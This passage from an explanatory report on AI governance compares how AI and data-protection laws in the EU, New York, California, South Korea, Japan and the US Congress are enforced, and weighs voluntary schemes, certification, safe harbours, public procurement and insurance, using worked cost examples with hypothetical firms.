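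Evidence of withdrawals under AI-specific laws is still anecdotal. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a notice on Hugging Face announcing the retirement of two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, both to tidy up the range of models and to prepare for the AI Act. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere.

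Such a withdrawal helps applicants if the tool discriminated and the employer's recruiters do not, but harms them if the recruiters are more biased than the tool. Local Law 144 would not reveal this harm because it does not require audits of human decisions.

Estimates of what it costs to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties are so far only forecasts, such as the one prepared for the Commission in 2021. Disclosure can also expose a company's secrets to competitors. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI asked a federal court to block AB 2013, California's separate law on training data. The company argued that its choice of datasets is valuable because competitors do not know it. An audit or a confidential report to a regulator would avoid much of this exposure, but would give the public less information.

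### Why some laws changed conduct and others mainly changed paperwork

Four features help explain the different results: how clearly a law says whom it covers, how likely a breach is to be discovered, what resources the authority has, and how serious the consequences of a breach are.

| Law | What decides whether it applies | How authorities mainly learn of breaches | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
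| GDPR | Almost any use of personal data | Complaints, companies' reports and investigations | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Local Law 144 | How much weight the employer gives the tool | Complaints | $1,500 per violation per day |
| SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | Published documents, companies' reports and whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Mainly the model's range of uses, with more duties for the most capable | Companies' reports, requests for information and tests | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

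Unclear scope did the most damage in New York, because neither researchers nor officials could tell who should have complied. The AI Act closes the loophole that New York left open, since a recruitment tool that ranks applicants remains high-risk however much weight recruiters give its score. SB 53 is clear about which companies it covers but leaves out many incidents that outsiders would want to know about.

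Detecting violations takes skill as well as access. The city and the comptroller reviewed the same companies' audits and reached very different results. The authority also has to look for companies that publish nothing. Wright and colleagues believed that New York's law gave the city no power to do this, while the comptroller concluded that the city had the power and rarely used it. Private lawsuits can also help enforce rules. Job applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144, but Shen and colleagues point out that private parties may be able to enforce AB 2013 through California's unfair competition law.

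As in Brackwell's case, a large fine can fail to deter a company that is unlikely to be caught. If a New York employer had a 2 per cent chance of being caught and paying the full $547,500 for a year-long violation, its expected penalty would be about $11,000. An audit that exposed it to a discrimination lawsuit could easily cost more. The GDPR's maximum fines are far higher, yet tracking in Android apps barely changed, perhaps because regulators could examine only a tiny share of millions of apps.

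Four laws are too few to show how much each feature matters, especially as they also regulate different things. The GDPR most clearly affected things a company can easily reduce, such as the amount of data it stores. Some of the AI Act's requirements are similar, since anyone with the right software can check whether an image carries a machine-readable mark. The requirement that a hiring tool be suitably accurate is much harder to check, so companies may find it easier to document compliance without improving the tool.

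## How have governments combined voluntary schemes with binding rules?

Most governments that have acted on AI combine voluntary schemes with binding rules. South Korea's AI law supports voluntary certificates and also imposes legal duties, while Japan's relies on guidance and investigations without fines. Some US states have offered or considered legal protection for companies that follow a standard or pass outside checks. Each combination depends on what a company gains by joining the voluntary part or loses by staying out, and governments have barely tested most of these incentives on AI.

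### The case for starting with voluntary schemes

According to Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, India's government concluded in its AI guidelines of November 2025 that the country does not yet need a dedicated AI law, because existing laws can govern how people use AI and the risks seen so far do not justify a new one. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked South Korea in 2025 not to make outside certification compulsory. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, also favours lighter rules, though it would keep binding ones where regulators can measure a result.

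Supporters of starting with voluntary schemes argue that regulators know too little to write good rules. ITIF gives the example of compute thresholds, which can miss a model that becomes much more powerful through a small amount of further training. A voluntary scheme lets officials see which tests and safeguards work before they require any. But a law can begin by requiring information, as California's SB 53 does, and leave the choice of safeguards to developers. Officials who rely on voluntary disclosure learn only what companies choose to tell them, so they may still know too little to write good rules.

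Technology also changes faster than statutes. Legislators can partly solve this by leaving details to rules that are easier to update. South Korea, for example, set its compute threshold in a decree, which the government can change without a parliamentary vote. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices agree in advance on a plan for future changes, according to Rost. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, but none used generative AI, so it may still have difficulty with the newest technology.

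Companies may be more candid if an admission cannot lead to a fine, and binding systems can offer similar protection to voluntary ones. US pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Pilots make these reports partly because they risk a penalty if they stay silent.

Small companies have fewer lawyers and less money for compliance. Park cites a survey in which Korean startups said the AI Basic Act was burdensome and that they were unprepared for it. Legislators can exempt small companies or simplify their paperwork, and this works well for rules on the most advanced models, which are expensive to train. It works less well for hiring software, since Larkfield's tool could rank a million applicants a year even though the company has only 60 employees.

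### The case for law first

In September 2026, advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute sent US Senate leaders a letter calling for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The signatories welcome tech companies' recent promises of transparency but object that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

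Voluntary schemes may miss the companies that most need them. For example, nine of ten developers might join a scheme that cuts each one's yearly chance of a serious accident from 4 to 1 per cent, while the tenth, whose chance is 20 per cent, stays out.

expected accidents before = 9 × 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.56

expected accidents after = 9 × 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.29

Ninety per cent of developers joined, but expected accidents fell by only about half, and the one developer that stayed out accounts for more than two-thirds of the remaining accidents. The best counterargument is that outsiders are not always the worst, since the companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than those that did not. Laws also miss companies that hide, as New York's hiring law probably did, but they give an authority grounds to act against any outsider it finds.

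Companies can also weaken or drop their promises, as four leading developers did with their pledges to pause. Governments retreat too. The EU, for example, postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months. But a legislature usually has to debate and vote on such a change in public, while a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes.

Competition can put careful companies at a disadvantage. Suppose testing costs Larkfield and its competitor Brackwell money and delays their products, but scandals drive away customers if neither tests. The figures below show Larkfield's yearly profit, and Brackwell faces the same choice.

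| | If Brackwell tests | If Brackwell skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield tests | €300,000 | €150,000 |
| Larkfield skips the tests | €400,000 | €250,000 |

Larkfield earns €100,000 more by skipping the tests, whatever Brackwell does. Both companies therefore skip them and earn €250,000 each, although each would earn €300,000 if both tested. A law with an expected penalty above €100,000 makes testing the better choice for each.

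A certificate could do the same if it brought in more than €100,000 a year in extra sales. This argument is strong where customers bear the harm and will pay to avoid it, but employers may pay little extra for a tool that treats applicants fairly. A national law, however, may not reach a foreign developer that sells nothing in the country.

The strength of each side's argument depends on the possible harm. A government can reasonably spend a few years learning from a voluntary scheme if mistakes would be small and reversible. Waiting for evidence is much more dangerous when one accident could kill thousands of people, and even a clumsy rule may then be justified despite its drawbacks.

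### The enforcement pyramid

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine persuasion and punishment. A regulator starts by persuading a company to fix a problem and becomes tougher only if the company does not cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base because regulators should use it most often. Warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties sit above it, and loss of the company's licence is at the top.

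Suppose an authority finds that Larkfield's tool wrongly rejects older applicants. Officials explain the fault and agree on a date for repairing it. If Larkfield misses the date, it receives a formal warning, then a fine, and finally an order to stop selling the tool. If it repairs the tool at any stage, the officials return to cooperating, so Larkfield gains by acting early.

Persuasion also saves the authority money. Suppose it finds faults at 100 companies, advice costs €1,000 per company, and a full legal case costs €50,000. If 80 companies repair the fault after receiving advice, the authority spends:

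100 × €1,000 + 20 × €50,000 = €1.1 million

Taking all 100 companies to court would cost €5 million. If the authority relies on voluntary repairs instead, it must be able to tell which companies repaired their products, or a company like Brackwell can promise repairs and change nothing. The penalties must also be credible, because many of the 80 companies that cooperated may have done so only to avoid them.

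Working up the pyramid takes time, so it suits faults that a company can correct before they do much damage. It is much less suited to a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, so a regulator may need to start near the top by blocking the model's release. Officials who negotiate with the same few companies for years may also become too sympathetic to them. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in the negotiations.

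### South Korea's certificates

South Korea's AI Basic Act contains both voluntary schemes and binding rules. Article 30, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", covers the voluntary part. The science ministry can give companies information and administrative help, and can help smaller ones pay for certification.

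Under South Korea's AI law, providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour" to have it inspected and certified in advance, according to *Korea's New AI Law* by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano. The law does not require them to obtain certification or an outside assessment. The main incentive is public business, because the government gives preference to certified high-impact systems. The law firm Shin & Kim advises companies that want to benefit from this preference to prepare for certification.

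The Act encourages impact assessments in the same way. These assessments examine how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. Companies should try to carry them out, and public bodies should give priority to products that have had one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* calls this use of public purchasing relatively novel.

Other duties are compulsory. Companies must tell users when a product uses high-impact or generative AI. Those that provide high-impact AI must also manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. The ministry can inspect a company and order it to correct a breach.

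Only some breaches lead directly to a fine. A company can be fined for failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying an order. If it neglects its risk management plan, it first receives an order and is fined only if it ignores that order. This resembles the enforcement pyramid, but the fines near the top are very small.

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. That is 0.003 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the levels at which a foreign provider needs a local representative. The ministry's power to suspend a service is a much greater threat, but it has little immediate force because the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least the first year. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists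 exceptions to this deferral for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, has already certified Gyeonggi Province's system for governing AI, according to Digital Today. The association based its review on ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI. The province's system gives the governor final responsibility. Like a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, this one covers how the organisation manages AI, not any particular tool.

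A 2026 amendment may weaken the incentive to seek certification. It tells public bodies to give priority to AI products in general when they buy goods and services. Under the draft decree described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), an industry association can qualify a product by confirming that it uses AI, without having to confirm that it is safe. If this confirmation is enough to win preference for a contract, a company has less reason to pay for a safety certificate.

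The Act also does little for people who are affected by AI but do not use it. Park points out that its main duties protect users, and only the impact assessment protects others. Because the user of Larkfield's tool is the employer, a rejected applicant would depend mainly on an assessment that Larkfield's customers only have to "endeavour" to carry out.

Park, who helped draft proposals for amending the Act, argues that the ministry made this problem worse by using detailed rules to soften the law without amending it. A presidential council has since called for amendments. The case qualifies the argument that laws are harder to weaken than promises, because a ministry can change a law's effect considerably if the statute leaves the important details to it.

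### Japan's law without fines

Park describes Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 as a "soft law" that relies on government guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's AI policies, but the Act does not fine those that fail to do so. Article 16 directs the government to analyse cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice based on its findings.

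Officials have said they could publish the names of companies in serious cases, although the Act does not expressly mention this. The threat would matter most to companies that depend on public trust. A bank accused of using unfair lending software could lose customers and attract its regulator's attention, while an anonymous developer of an app that makes fake nude images might lose nothing or even gain publicity.

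Japan's inquiry into Grok, xAI's chatbot, is an example of what the Japanese government can do without fines. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok, the government asked the company behind the social network X to improve its safeguards. Regulators elsewhere, including some that can impose large fines, were investigating Grok at the same time, so any improvement is weak evidence that Japan's approach works on its own.

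Japan's other laws, including those on privacy, copyright and defamation, still apply to AI. The Act is weakest against harms that those laws do not cover. If a developer refuses to follow advice about a dangerous but lawful model, the Act gives the government no stronger measure.

### Legal protection in exchange for outside checks

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have applied this idea to AI. Under an early version of the bill, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to be certified could have used its certification as a defence if someone sued it over certain injuries or property damage.

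Certification could save developers a lot of money if it reduced their losses from lawsuits. If a developer expects to lose €10 million a year in lawsuits, and certification would reduce this to €4 million, it would gain by spending anything less than €6 million a year on the audit and the required safeguards. Companies facing the most lawsuits would have the most to gain, so this approach might attract some of the risky developers that other voluntary schemes miss.

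But if the safeguards fail to prevent accidents, the developer's €6 million saving comes from people who were harmed and can no longer win compensation. Private certifiers might also compete for clients by offering easier audits. A lax certifier would do more damage than under an ordinary certification scheme, because its certificates would weaken victims' legal rights as well as mislead buyers.

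Full immunity for certified developers ends a victim's case, whereas under a rebuttable presumption the court starts by assuming the developer took reasonable care, and the victim can still win by proving otherwise. A presumption offers developers less certainty but keeps some pressure on them to take care after they receive a certificate.

Texas has a related defence in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. A company can use the defence if, for example, it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or if it finds the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised framework such as NIST's. This gives companies a reason to look for faults, but no outsider has to verify that they followed the framework. A court would have to judge that later, probably from the company's own records.

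### Public contracts and insurance

A government can make certification a condition of its contracts without requiring it of everyone. Britain has done this with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic computer security. Since 2014, suppliers have needed it for certain central government contracts, such as those that involve personal information. Small British organisations that certify their whole business can also receive cyber insurance as part of the package.

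The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. Self-selection could explain much of that difference, and much of the safety record of Responsible Care's members.

Conditions in public contracts work best where the state is a major customer. A developer of software for hospitals or the police may have to accept almost any reasonable condition, while a company that sells chatbots to teenagers can ignore them. Purchasers who want to know, for example, whether a hiring tool discriminates also need to choose a certificate that covers the product itself.

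Insurers could cover more companies if a law required AI developers to carry liability insurance, much as drivers must insure their cars. An insurer could then refuse a careless developer or charge it more. To do this, insurers need enough past losses to estimate the risk, and for advanced AI there are few. The worst disasters could also cost more than an insurer can pay, so it would bear only a fraction of the loss. Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to catastrophes.

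### The US Congress and the states

The United States had no general federal AI law when its AI debate intensified in 2026, but several states had their own rules. Park reports that the Trump administration tried in 2025 to use the budget law to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but that the Senate passed the law without that clause. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate on six subjects, including protecting children and enabling innovation.

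In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI.

Senators then considered stronger measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others) and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so companies would get one set of rules in return for a much stronger federal regulator.

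Other proposals focused on particular tools. One measure would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that include a role for federal testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have their own bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also have one, and pressed for a vote on it in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

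Anthropic circulated a draft as well, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, it would let evaluators work without a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates criticised the draft as too weak. Licensing would let officials remove an evaluator that passed every model, and proving that a catastrophe is imminent may be impossible until it is almost too late. But court review would protect developers from an official who blocked a model for political reasons. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because its wording was too imprecise.

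The dispute over state laws is partly about cost. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so 50 different sets of tests and reports could be expensive without making anyone safer. One state could also in effect set the rules for the whole country. These are good reasons for a single federal standard, provided it is strong and arrives on time.

The organisations behind the September letter want federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. They fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with weaker national ones. Another danger is that Congress could cancel state duties immediately while a federal agency took years to write replacements. The EU's late standards show how long such work can take. Congress could avoid this gap by overriding each state duty only when a matching federal duty begins.

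### How the approaches compare

The table below compares typical versions of each approach. "Mixed regime" means a binding law with a voluntary part, such as South Korea's. A scheme's details can matter more than its category, since a strict certificate required for government contracts may have more effect than a statute nobody enforces.

| | Voluntary scheme alone | Certification | Mixed regime | Statute |
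|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that join | Organisations or products that apply, within the certificate's scope | Everyone the law covers for the binding part, and volunteers for the rest | Everyone the law covers, if the authority can find them |
| Speed | Months; Seoul signatories had about nine to publish a framework | Months for a company, but often years to write the standard | Voluntary part can start while officials write detailed rules | Often years; more than six from the EU's proposal to its main high-risk duties |
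| Verification | Mostly by the company | By a certifier that the company usually pays | By certifiers for volunteers, and by authorities for legal duties | By the company, an outside body or an authority |
| Penalty | Lost reputation | Loss of the certificate | Lost contracts or legal protection, with orders and sometimes fines | Fines and orders; up to 7% of turnover under the EU AI Act |
| Cost to a company | Low unless the promise requires tests or delays | Audit fees, paperwork and any improvements needed to pass | Cost of the legal duties, plus certification for those that want its benefits | Potentially high; an EU estimate put the first year at €216,000 or more for one product |
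| Ease of withdrawal | The company can leave or rewrite its promise | The company can let the certificate lapse | Companies can leave the voluntary part, and officials may soften the rest | Companies cannot opt out, but legislators can amend the law and authorities can delay enforcement |
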